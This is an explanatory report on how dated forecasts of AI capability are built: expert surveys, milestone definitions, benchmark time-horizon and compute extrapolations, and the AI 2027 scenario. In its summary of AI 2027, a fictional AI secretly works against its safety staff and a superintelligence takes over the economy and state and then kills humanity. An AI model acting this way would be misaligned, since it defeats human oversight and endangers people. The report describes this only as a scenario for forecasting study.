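# Dated forecasts of AI capability: how they are built, why some contain sudden jumps, and the objections to naming a year

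## What a dated AI forecast consists of

A dated forecast of AI capability consists of a milestone the forecaster has defined, such as AI that can do all the programming at a leading AI company, and either a single year for its arrival or probabilities spread over many years. Some researchers survey specialists, some project the growth of computing power or extend a trend in test results, and forecasting platforms pool the estimates of many participants. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare the results in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models largely drafted and the human authors checked. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave even odds of "high-level machine intelligence", roughly machines that outperform people at every task, by 2047. On the platform Metaculus, the corresponding date for artificial general intelligence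 (AGI) was about 2033 in early 2026, though under rules that set a lower bar than many definitions of AGI.

A scenario forecast describes one possible future as a sequence of dated events involving companies, governments and particular AI systems. It specifies details that a bare date leaves open, and each one makes the story less likely to come true exactly as told. Eli Lifland, a co-author of this report's main example, AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, accepts this trade-off in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. He also explains that the writers did not simply choose the most likely event for each month, because a plausible story needs some individually improbable events. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening in any given month, a writer who always picks the most likely outcome will leave it out of a two-year story, although the chance of it happening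 at least once in those 24 months is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%.

Both sorts of forecast raise two questions. How does the way people build them produce the dates, and the sudden jumps in capability that some contain? And should a forecaster name a year at all when the uncertainty spans decades?

### Median, most likely year and percentiles

The invented forecast below spreads the arrival of a milestone over the coming decades.

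| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 16% | 21% |
| 2028 | 13% | 34% |
| 2029 | 10% | 44% |
| 2030 | 8% | 52% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 72% |
| 2036–2050 | 18% | 90% |
| Later or never | 10% | 100% |

The most likely single year, or mode, is 2027, but the chance that the milestone has arrived by the end of that year is only 21%. The median date is 2030, when the running total in the last column passes 50%. The running total reaches 10% during 2027 (the 10th percentile) and 90% at the end of 2050 (the 90th percentile). Forecasters call the period between those two dates an 80% interval, and would abbreviate this forecast as "2030 (2027 to 2050)".

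The median year in such a forecast is later than the mode, the single most likely year, because the distribution is lopsided. The milestone cannot arrive before today, but it could arrive decades after the mode or never. These late possibilities move the median later without changing the mode. An average year is useless as a summary because "never" has no date to include in the average.

Real forecasts can have the same shape. In *Timelines Forecast*, an appendix to *AI 2027*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) reported that Lifland's overall forecast for a "superhuman coder" had a median of 2030, with an 80% interval from 2026 to beyond 2050. Their models still had 2027 among the most likely single years, so someone who cites 2027 and someone who cites 2030 may be relying on the same probabilities.

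### From a milestone to a date

Most quantitative forecasts follow the same few steps: define the milestone, choose something measurable that leads to it, extend that quantity into the future, allow for AI speeding up its own development, and report the result. The simpler of Lifland and Jurkovic's two models is a convenient example because a reader can work through its core by hand.

The AI Futures Project's earlier work used a milestone called the superhuman coder, which is AI that can do any coding task the leading company's best engineer can do, far faster and more cheaply. Under the full definition, the company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best of those engineers. The project's later work uses a different milestone, the Automated Coder, which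 is AI so useful that a company would rather lose its entire human software staff than give up AI for coding.

Nobody can directly measure how far today's AI is from such a milestone, so the forecaster needs a proxy that researchers can measure now. It usually comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, which means that the best models score too near the maximum for the scores to distinguish them. Lifland and Jurkovic used the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. The evaluation organisation METR estimates it from a suite of mostly software tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic started from 15 minutes at 80% success, for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025.

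Extending the trend then means counting doublings. Jurkovic's central guess was that a superhuman coder needs a time horizon of about a month and a half of work, or 250 hours. That is 1,000 times the starting value, or about ten doublings (a factor of 1,024). At the model's central estimate of 4.5 months per doubling, ten doublings take 45 months, from March 2025 to December 2028. The threshold is probably the weakest number in this calculation. Lifland's central guess for it was ten years of work, which requires about six more doublings and adds a little over two years.

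The sum also assumes a fixed pace of progress, but AI already helps the people who build AI and may help them much more later. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) accounts for this feedback by estimating how long human researchers would need on their own and then how much AI would speed them up. If AI made the work five times as fast, work that would take four years unaided would take under ten months.

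Lifland and Jurkovic ran a Monte Carlo simulation to turn single guesses into a spread of dates. A computer draws a value for each uncertain input from its assumed range, calculates the arrival date, and repeats this many times. The resulting dates give the median and percentiles. When the model included some probability that doublings become faster, and allowed for AI assistance, running costs and unreleased models, Jurkovic's median was 2027, with an 80% interval from 2025 to 2033. He then used his judgement again to account for factors outside the models, and gave 2028 (2026 to 2040). All these dates assume no large catastrophe, no slowdown by governments or companies, and no serious disruption of supply.

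A survey respondent may go through some version of these steps mentally, or none of them, but reports only the date, so readers can't tell which assumption it depends on. This is one reason to spend more time on explicit models than their accuracy so far would justify.

Some of those models extrapolate computing power instead of a test result. Training compute is the number of additions and multiplications a computer performs to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). By the AI Futures Project's figures, GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train and GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵, about 67 times as many. These counts leave out improvements in algorithms, which produce more capability from the same number of operations. Effective compute accounts for both by multiplying the increase in operations by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. For example, a model trained with ten times the operations,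 using methods that need only a third as many for the same result, has thirty times the effective compute.

Lifland told AXRP that his group plots the time horizon against effective compute rather than calendar time. A straight line against calendar time does not account for two possible changes in the trend. Investment in chips and the number of researchers cannot keep growing as fast as they have been, which would slow the trend, while automated research could speed it up.

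### The story told in *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. He wrote *AI 2027* with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Lifland and Romeo Dean, and the group published it on 3 April 2025. *AI 2027* begins in mid-2025, covers several months per chapter at first, and goes month by month from January 2027.

A fictional American company, OpenBrain, focuses on building AI that speeds up AI research. By early 2026 its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI help. China steals its best model in February 2027, and OpenBrain develops a superhuman coder in March. By September a successor surpasses every human at AI research, and safety staff find signs that it is working against them. In October, after a leak to the press, a committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to continue.

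If they race, artificial superintelligence (AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task) arrives in December 2027. It gradually comes to run the economy and the state, and in 2030 it kills humanity with a biological weapon. If they slow down, the company returns to designs whose reasoning people can monitor and builds a superintelligence that serves the committee. Lifland included the second ending partly to work out what success would require and partly to avoid giving an impression of certainty.

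The AI Futures Project states in its notes that the year in *AI 2027* was roughly the authors' most likely one, though their medians were later. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that events have since moved at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

AI 2027 has five appendices, collected on AI Futures Project's *Research* page. They cover computing power, the date of the superhuman coder, the speed of progress after it, the goals that AI systems might acquire, and the security of AI companies. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, credits them with turning the story into a contribution to a research debate. Lifland makes a more modest claim for the two appendices about dates. He says the group wrote them late, when moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have required a great deal of rewriting, and that they mainly explain the group's reasoning. They did influence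 the spacing of the milestones, but the plot is not the output of a model.

### Three meanings of "sudden jump"

A sudden jump is far more progress in a short period than the earlier trend would have produced. Arguments about whether AI will make such a jump often go wrong because people use the term for three different patterns.

One kind of jump is a step in a measured series. A new model scores well above the trend set by its predecessors, and progress may then continue at the old rate. If a quantity doubles every seven months, a model at four times the trend value is fourteen months ahead of the trend. Sarma and colleagues mention a possible case from December 2025, when METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours at 50% success, above the exponential trend. A single result like this could be a real step, a measurement error, or the first sign of a faster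 trend.

A faster trend is a lasting increase in the rate of progress, and it can matter even if no individual model stands out. *AI 2027* cites METR's finding that time horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months from 2024 onward. Over two years, the faster rate multiplies the time horizon by 64, compared with about 11 at the slower rate. Most of the drama in *AI 2027* comes from faster trends. In June 2027 of the story, OpenBrain's algorithms advance ten times as fast as they would with human researchers alone. Overall progress is only about five times as fast, because roughly half of it had come from growing computing power, which still grows at its normal speed. A tenfold multiplier also does not guarantee tenfold progress for long, because researchers run out of easy improvements ten times sooner.

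The remaining pattern is a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The second takes 4.05 months, the third about 3.6, and the infinite series of doublings takes 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months in total. If every doubling took 4.5 months, only ten would fit in that time.

An AI's time horizon, the task length at which its success rate drops below 50%, could be infinite even if its abilities were finite. Lifland argues that AI might eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, in which case its success rate would not drop below 50% at any length. A technological singularity, meaning runaway technological progress, is a much stronger claim, and practical limits on research bear on it directly. According to one study listed in Epoch AI's July 2026 report *The future of AI*, limits on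 how much work can proceed in parallel could delay a singularity even after AI has taken over research and development.

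## How the definition of the milestone moves the date

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016 about when machines will be able to do all human work. It asks the question in two ways. In 2023 respondents gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the even-odds date for every occupation was 69 years later, in 2116. The two dates should be close together, because occupations consist of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to do every job.

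### The survey behind the two dates

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They contacted researchers who had published in the previous year at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them (15%) took part. Of these, 1,714 answered the question about tasks, which concerned "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), and 774 answered the one about occupations, which concerned "full automation of labor".

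Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, for example a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The average curve reaches 50% in 2047, which need not be any individual's median date. If one person gives a 90% chance by 2047 and another gives 10%, the average is 50%, although neither person gave that probability. The 2023 survey had almost four times as many respondents as the 2022 one, so its estimate of the average opinion was more precise, but Grace and colleagues warn that individual opinions had not converged.

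Respondents to both questions read the same instruction, "Think feasibility, not adoption," so the definitions do not differ on whether adoption counts. Sarma and colleagues nevertheless describe full automation of labour as a matter of economic deployment as well as capability. That could help explain the 69-year gap if some respondents ignored the instruction.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason for the gap, but they mention two differences in how they asked the questions. Only the HLMI question included the instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Before dating full automation of labour, respondents also had to date the automation of four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and think of an occupation that would be among the last to go. The second difference seems more likely to explain the gap. Someone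 who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who has read the words "every task" and pictured typical tasks. The first difference could delay the median by seven decades only if respondents thought a very severe disruption was very likely.

Respondents also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. Extending that rate forward gave a median projection of 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years respondents gave for HLMI and far from the 93 they gave for full automation of labour. This projection applies to single areas of AI and assumes a steady pace, so it is weak evidence that the earlier date better reflects what researchers expect.

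### The main milestones side by side

Other forecasters date different milestones. Metaculus runs one question on "weak" AGI and another on "strong" AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, surveys a standing panel of AI experts. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) contains the panel's definition of AGI. The AI Futures Project uses several milestones, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) focuses on one called the Superhuman AI Researcher.

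| Milestone | What AI must be able to do | Physical work? |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (AI Impacts) | "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | Yes |
| Full automation of labour (AI Impacts) | Do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes |
| Weak AGI (Metaculus) | Pass a list of tests within one system, including conversation, school mathematics and a video game | No |
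| Strong AGI (Metaculus) | Pass a harder list, including a two-hour conversation test and the assembly of a model car | One task |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | No |
| Automated Coder (AI Futures Project) | Code so usefully that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding | No |
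| Superhuman Coder (AI Futures Project) | Do any coding task of the company's best engineer, far faster and more cheaply | No |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (AI Futures Project) | Do research so well that a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI | No |
| Top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI (AI Futures Project) | Match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | No |

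These milestones differ in difficulty and in how anyone would know they had been reached. A Metaculus question resolves when a system passes the listed tests, even if it still cannot do an ordinary office job. The Automated Coder is defined by a choice between all of a company's engineers and all its coding AI, which no company is likely to face. The Forecasting Research Institute asks when more than half of its own panel will agree that AGI exists, so its date also depends on how long the panel takes to be convinced. Even careful authors find it hard to keep a definition consistent. A footnote to the same post describes AGI as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher bar than the 90th percentile in the main text.

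A narrower milestone usually gets an earlier date. The institute's experts gave a median of 2030 for AI that succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. Their median for AGI was 2050, under a condition described below. They evidently think a lot of difficult work remains between scoring well on long coding tasks and being competent in all office professions.

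A change of milestone can also hide part of a change in the forecast. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced the Automated Coder, a milestone that is easier to reach than the Superhuman Coder of *AI 2027*. That should have brought the date forward, yet the new model put full coding automation about three to five years later than the old one, largely because the project now expected less help from AI before that point. A reader who compares only the two dates may therefore underestimate how far the forecast moved.

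The date also depends on whether the milestone is AI being able to do jobs or actually doing them. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2034. He separately gives even odds that it would then take less than ten years for AI to actually do half of those jobs, allowing for regulation and the work of fitting AI to each use. Adding the two medians gives about 2044 for AI doing half of those jobs, though this is only a rough guide because medians do not strictly add.

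### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

How a question is asked can move the date even when the milestone stays the same. To measure this, Grace and colleagues split their respondents at random. Half estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. The other half estimated the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 50 years. Each person saw the same format throughout the survey.

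The half of respondents who supplied years reached a 50% chance after 17 years, while the half who supplied probabilities reached it after 34. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had shown an effect in the same direction. A respondent with a settled opinion would give the same forecast in either format. For example, someone who thinks there is a 50% chance within 17 years should put the chance within 20 years slightly above 50%.

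Because the survey assigned the formats at random to large groups, differences of opinion between the groups are very unlikely to explain a twofold gap. Many respondents probably had no settled probabilities for different dates and worked them out on the spot, starting from whatever numbers the question contained. The published median of 2047, about 24 years after the survey, combines the two formats, so it depends partly on the decision to use both equally. A survey with only fixed probabilities would have given a median around 2040, and one with only fixed years around 2057.

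The surveys can still track change despite this effect. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes its questions as nearly identical to those of 2022, so the bias should be similar in both years. Even the longer of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. Respondents in 2023 did expect the milestone sooner, although how much sooner depends on the question format.

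### Newer medians and their conditions

AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the group sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median forecast was 2042 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2098 for the automation of all occupations.

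| Survey | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Between 2016 and 2022, researchers' forecast for HLMI moved one year earlier while their forecast for full automation of labour moved 28 years later, so the definition affected even the direction of change. Both forecasts have since moved earlier, but the 56-year gap between them is still far longer than the 18 years that respondents expected to wait for HLMI.

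The 2042 figure is also older than its publication date suggests, because respondents answered before any of the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 existed. Portfolio adds that the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, since those companies now publish less in the conferences and journals from which AI Impacts drew its list.

The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and its often-quoted median of 2050 is conditional. Institute staff first asked for the probability that most panellists will agree that AGI exists before 2100, and the median answer was 80%. They then asked when this would happen *if* it happened before 2100. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

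Multiplying each of these by 80% removes the condition. The chance of AGI becomes 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, and 60% by 2065, which puts the unconditional median at roughly 2057. The calculation is approximate, because the expert with the median probability and the expert with the median date may be different people. But it shows why the eight years between the panel's conditional 2050 and AI Impacts' 2042 should not be read as the difference between the two forecasts.

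The HLMI date is conditional on nothing seriously disrupting science. If a respondent thinks there is some chance of a major war or a long ban on AI research, their unconditional date is later than the one they gave. Lifland and colleagues likewise assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". On that assumption, in November 2026, all the project's forecasters thought that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had put Kokotajlo's median for the less demanding Automated Coder in mid-2028. The main reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate.

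Grace and colleagues quote a Metaculus median that fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. By early 2026 it was about 2033. Sarma and colleagues report that the platform's forecast wait for AGI has shrunk from about 50 years to about five, even for questions that require robotics. Passing a list of tests is easier than doing every human job, so the earlier Metaculus dates do not by themselves contradict the later survey dates.

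### Whether experts in AI can forecast AI

One objection to all these surveys is that they ask the wrong people. Someone who designs neural networks may know little about chip supply, investment or regulation, and may never have checked their own predictions against the outcome. Grace and colleagues largely accept this. They cite research in which subject specialists forecast poorly, and treat the framing effect and the wide spread of answers as signs that their own respondents are not accurate forecasters. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people, though this also makes it less likely that enthusiasts and campaigners dominate the sample.

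Averaging many people's answers reduces random errors but not errors they all share. Suppose each person's date is wrong by a random amount, typically 40 years, and everyone's date is also 10 years too late. The random error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so with 1,714 respondents it falls to 40 ÷ √1,714, or about one year. The shared error stays at 10 years however many people answer. The framing experiment shows that shared errors exist and can be large, because a change of format alone moved a whole group's answer by 17 years.

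A better defence of pooled judgement is that it can include things that formal models leave out. A researcher may have noticed that a method works unusually well, or that a promising line of work has stalled, without being able to express this as a parameter. Explicit models have not been more consistent than judgement. Grace and colleagues cite a review in which the models' median dates ran from 2052 to beyond 3000, depending on what each one extrapolated, while the judgement-based medians they list, apart from those for full automation of labour, fall between 2031 and 2060. This narrower range does not prove accuracy, since forecasters read each other's forecasts. HLMI respondents are also told to assume no major disruption, which means leaving out some of the factors that judgement is supposed to capture.

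Another response is to ask superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly in tournaments about geopolitics. The Forecasting Research Institute includes them in its panel alongside AI experts. The experts gave the questions some thought, spending a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In the 2026 round, both groups gave AGI an 80% chance before 2100, and the superforecasters' conditional median was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. If AI experts named early dates merely because they lacked forecasting skill or overrated their own field, superforecasters should have named later ones.

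This answers only part of the objection. Accuracy on elections and wars over a year or two may not carry over to a technology decades away, and the panel's forecasts about AI are only beginning to be tested against results. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, has compared five groups of forecasters, and its *Shrinking AGI timelines* concludes that there are only "different groups of experts with different weaknesses".

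### Disagreement about the same milestone

Differences in definition probably don't explain all the disagreement about dates. A tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 provides a fairly direct test. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports on its 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, who spent four months forecasting and discussing the same questions. On one question, they forecast when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, so everyone was dating the same event. The superforecasters put the chance by 2050 at 20.5% and the experts at 45.5%. Only about 30 superforecasters and 15 experts answered this question, so the exact figures are uncertain, but misunderstanding is unlikely to explain a more than twofold difference after months of discussion.

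The split between these groups had nearly disappeared by 2026, but forecasts still differed. On the question about eight-hour software tasks, which METR's benchmark defines with little ambiguity, Forecasting Research Institute staff found medians of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

People who closely follow the same news and use the same definitions can still disagree about the date. The AI commentator thezvi had read the same METR findings as the AI Futures Project and, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts its definition of the Superhuman AI Researcher, but thinks the milestone has somewhat less than a 50% chance of arriving in 2027. The gap is small, since both sides regard 2027 as a serious possibility.

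The gap between the AI Futures Project and the expert panel is much larger. Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. They describe it as able to automate all white-collar work, which requires at least as much skill as the panel's AGI. The panel's answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Some of the difference comes from the conditions attached to each forecast. The panel's AGI must be on sale, reasonably cheap and widely recognised, while the AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. The panel also answered six months earlier, before the METR findings. But only very long delays in release and recognition would move a date around 2028 into the 2040s or 2050s, so most of the gap must come from different beliefs about how fast AI is improving and whether AI research will speed itself up.

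A definition can also leave so much to judgement that people who share it disagree about whether it has already been met. In October 2026 Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, defining AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. According to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, 22.3% answered that AGI already exists, another 24.3% expected it within two years, and 3.9% thought it impossible. The sample is small, but the respondents were judging the same AI systems in the same week.

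## Dating a milestone from computing power

Forecasters who work from computing power assume that some amount of training computation would be enough to reach the milestone. They estimate that amount, project how quickly the largest training runs will grow, and name the year when a run would first be that large. They measure both the amount and the runs in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computation.

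### The calculation, with a toy example

If growth is constant, the arithmetic fits on one line:

years until the milestone = log(effective compute required ÷ effective compute today) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

The growth factor is the yearly growth in physical computation multiplied by the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. Physical computation has grown because companies have been spending roughly 2.5 times as much on their largest training runs each year, a dollar buys about 1.4 to 1.6 times as many operations as it did a year earlier, and training runs have become longer. Epoch AI's trend estimates put the growth in physical computation at four to five times a year and the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about three times a year, for a growth factor of 12 to 15. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) uses slightly lower Epoch figures, 3.6 for physical computation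 and 3.0 for algorithms, for a growth factor of 10.7.

The estimate of algorithmic progress is less certain than the estimate of physical computation. Researchers can calculate physical computation from the number of chips and the length of the training run, but they have to infer algorithmic progress from how much computation different models needed to reach the same score. Alexander notes that the measured rate of this progress varies about tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

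In a toy example, the largest training run today uses 5 × 10²⁶ effective FLOP. One forecaster thinks the milestone needs 10³⁰ and another thinks it needs 10³³.

| Growth in effective compute | Years to 10³⁰ | Years to 10³³ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15x a year | 2.8 | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| 4x a year | 5.5 | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| 15x for three years, then 4x | 2.8 | 7.6 | 4.8 |

The forecasters disagree about the requirement by a factor of 1,000, but if computing power grows 15x a year, their dates are only two and a half years apart. At 4x a year, the dates are five years apart. The faster the growth, the less uncertainty about the requirement affects the date. The last row is probably the most realistic, and the slowdown there delays only the later date.

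Growth in effective compute could plausibly slow to about 4x a year. If spending stopped growing while chips kept improving by 1.4x a year and algorithms by 3x, the combined growth would be 4.2x, or less if researchers also needed more computing power to keep finding better algorithms. Spending growth has to slow eventually, because eight more years at 2.5x would raise the cost of a $1 billion training run to $1.5 trillion.

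### From the speed of the brain to the cost of training one

The growth rates come from records of what companies have built. No such records exist for the computing power a milestone requires, and for decades forecasters based that figure on the human brain.

The AI Futures Project traces the method to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who estimated how many operations per second the brain performs and when computers would match it. In 1988 Moravec, a roboticist, predicted human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, has predicted it for 2029 since 1999. Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, has given even odds of human-level AI by 2028 since 2001. The project considers these forecasts surprisingly good compared with what their contemporaries would have said. That may be right, but Moravec's first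 date was wrong, and Kurzweil's and Legg's dates have not arrived yet.

A computer as fast as a brain is of little use without a program to run on it, so in 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked how much computation it would take to *train* such a program. Her milestone was "transformative AI", meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. According to Epoch AI's guide to her report, she treated the brain as a proof of concept. She reasoned that some process produced a general intelligence, so the computation used in that process suggests how much a machine might need.

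What counts as "training" a brain is far from obvious, so Cotra used six answers, which she called biological anchors. The lifetime anchor counts the computation a brain performs while growing up. Her median for it was about 10²⁸ FLOP, and she gave it only 5% of the weight. The evolution anchor counts all the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons, which is vastly more. Another anchor starts from the genome. She put most weight on the remaining three, which are based on a hypothetical neural network that does about as much computation per second as the brain. They use results from machine learning to estimate how much data the network would need.

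These three anchors differ in "horizon length", the amount of experience that makes up one useful piece of training data. A system that can tell within a second whether it acted well needs one second of computation per data point, while a system that has to wait a year needs about 30 million times as much. Cotra's long-horizon anchor uses data points lasting several years.

She combined the anchors into one probability distribution, reserving 10% for the possibility that all of them were too low. She then projected the price of computation, companies' willingness to spend and the efficiency of algorithms, and got a median of about 2050.

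### Davidson's model and GATE

Cotra's method dates a single milestone. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy covers the period leading up to it, when AI can do some work but not all of it. He measures AI by the share of cognitive tasks it could readily perform, weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably adapt their work to the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority.

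Davidson's median estimate of the compute needed to train AI that can do essentially all these tasks was 10³⁶ FLOP, using 2020 algorithms. He also introduced the effective FLOP gap, which is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do 100% of the tasks than AI that can do 20%. His best guess was four orders of magnitude (10,000 times as much), though he thought one to eight was plausible. In his model, spending grows as AI becomes more useful, and AI speeds up research, a feedback discussed later in this report.

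With Davidson's own settings, the model gave about 2040. His report also compares medians from full probability distributions, which are 2043 for his model and 2053 for Cotra's. Both models used the same distribution of requirements, so the ten-year difference comes entirely from what happens before the crossing: higher spending, help from AI, and the option of running trained AI on enormous amounts of computing power.

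Epoch AI's *GATE* (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025) uses the same idea in a model of the world economy. Cotra had to assume how much companies would be willing to spend. GATE calculates spending by having an imaginary planner divide each year's output between consumption, chips, research and other investment to maximise the long-run value of consumption. Automation raises output, which pays for more chips.

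The requirement enters through two numbers that users can change. *T* is the effective compute needed to automate all tasks, and *G* is the FLOP gap, here the number of orders of magnitude between the point where automation begins to spread and *T*. Inside the gap, the share of tasks that AI can automate is

share = *s* + (1 − *s*) × (*G* − orders of magnitude still missing) ÷ *G*

where *s* is the share already automated at the start. With invented values of *s* = 5%, *T* = 10³³ and *G* = 4, automation starts to spread at 10²⁹ FLOP. At 10³¹, two orders are missing and the share is 5% + 95% × 2/4 = 52.5%. The other 47.5% of tasks would take another 1.7 years at 15x growth or 3.3 years at 4x.

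GATE also limits how far hardware and algorithms can improve. Its starting value for hardware comes from Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second and costs about $40,000. That works out to roughly 10¹⁸ operations a year for each dollar of hardware. By default, this figure can rise at most 100,000-fold within today's chip technology, and algorithms can become at most 10,000 times as efficient. Epoch AI's researchers call the limit on algorithms highly speculative and let users set it anywhere from 50-fold to 100-million-fold.

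According to the AI Futures Project, GATE with its median parameters reaches the milestone in 2034. Epoch AI does not present this date as its own forecast. Its documentation describes GATE's outputs as conditional on the chosen assumptions, and recommends using the model to study the general pattern of automation because the exact numbers are much less reliable.

### Why Davidson's date moved from 2040 to 2030

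The earlier forecasts went wrong mainly by underestimating algorithmic progress. Alexander reports that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, while Epoch's later data showed 10.7x. Their estimates for spending and the price of computation were close, but they assumed algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and the actual gain was about 200%.

Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from one paper, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, on image recognition. They found that by 2019 a model needed 44 times less computation than in 2012 to match AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, so the computation needed had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower, because researchers can't directly optimise for something nobody has built. Her argument was sensible, but the adjustment should have gone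 in the other direction, because AlexNet's performance was an easy target by 2019 and efficiency at the frontier was improving much faster. Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had spent the least time on.

An error in the growth rate moves the forecast date more than a similar error in the requirement because it compounds every year. Alexander describes the distance from the AI of 2020 to the milestone as about twelve orders of magnitude. Growth of 3.6x a year takes 21.6 years to cover that distance, and growth of 10.7x takes 11.7. Counting from 2020, the faster rate moves the milestone from about 2041 to about 2031. A tenfold error in the requirement would have moved it by less than two years at either rate. This calculation is only a rough check, since the real models assume that spending growth slows over time, but it gives about the right shift.

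Alexander takes the corrected date from John Crox, who reran Davidson's model in 2025 and got about 2030. Crox changed both the growth rates and the compute requirement. Faster growth alone moved full automation from 2040 to late 2034. He based the new requirement on current AI instead of the brain. He judged that the best systems of late 2024, at about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, could automate around 2.5% of AI research tasks. By Davidson's estimates, getting from there to 100% takes about 200,000 times as much effective compute, so Crox's requirement was 2 × 10³² effective FLOP, nearly four orders of magnitude below Davidson's. The new requirement alone moved the date to 2032. With both changes, the central date was late 2028, and Crox's average across faster and slower scenarios was 2030.

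So new data on growth explain only part of the ten-year shift. The lower requirement contributed at least as much, and it depends on the 2.5% figure, which Crox himself found hard to support with evidence.

### Objections to the requirement

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the biological anchors from the start. He argued that evolution and machine learning are such different processes that we can infer little about one from the amount of computation the other used. The evolution anchor is especially open to this objection because nearly all the computation in it comes from nematodes, tiny worms whose nervous systems contributed nothing obvious to human intelligence.

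Alexander replies that the strange anchors hardly matter, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel, and keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. This shows that the strange anchors had little effect on the date, but not that the middle anchor is right. Alexander admits that its apparent success may have been luck.

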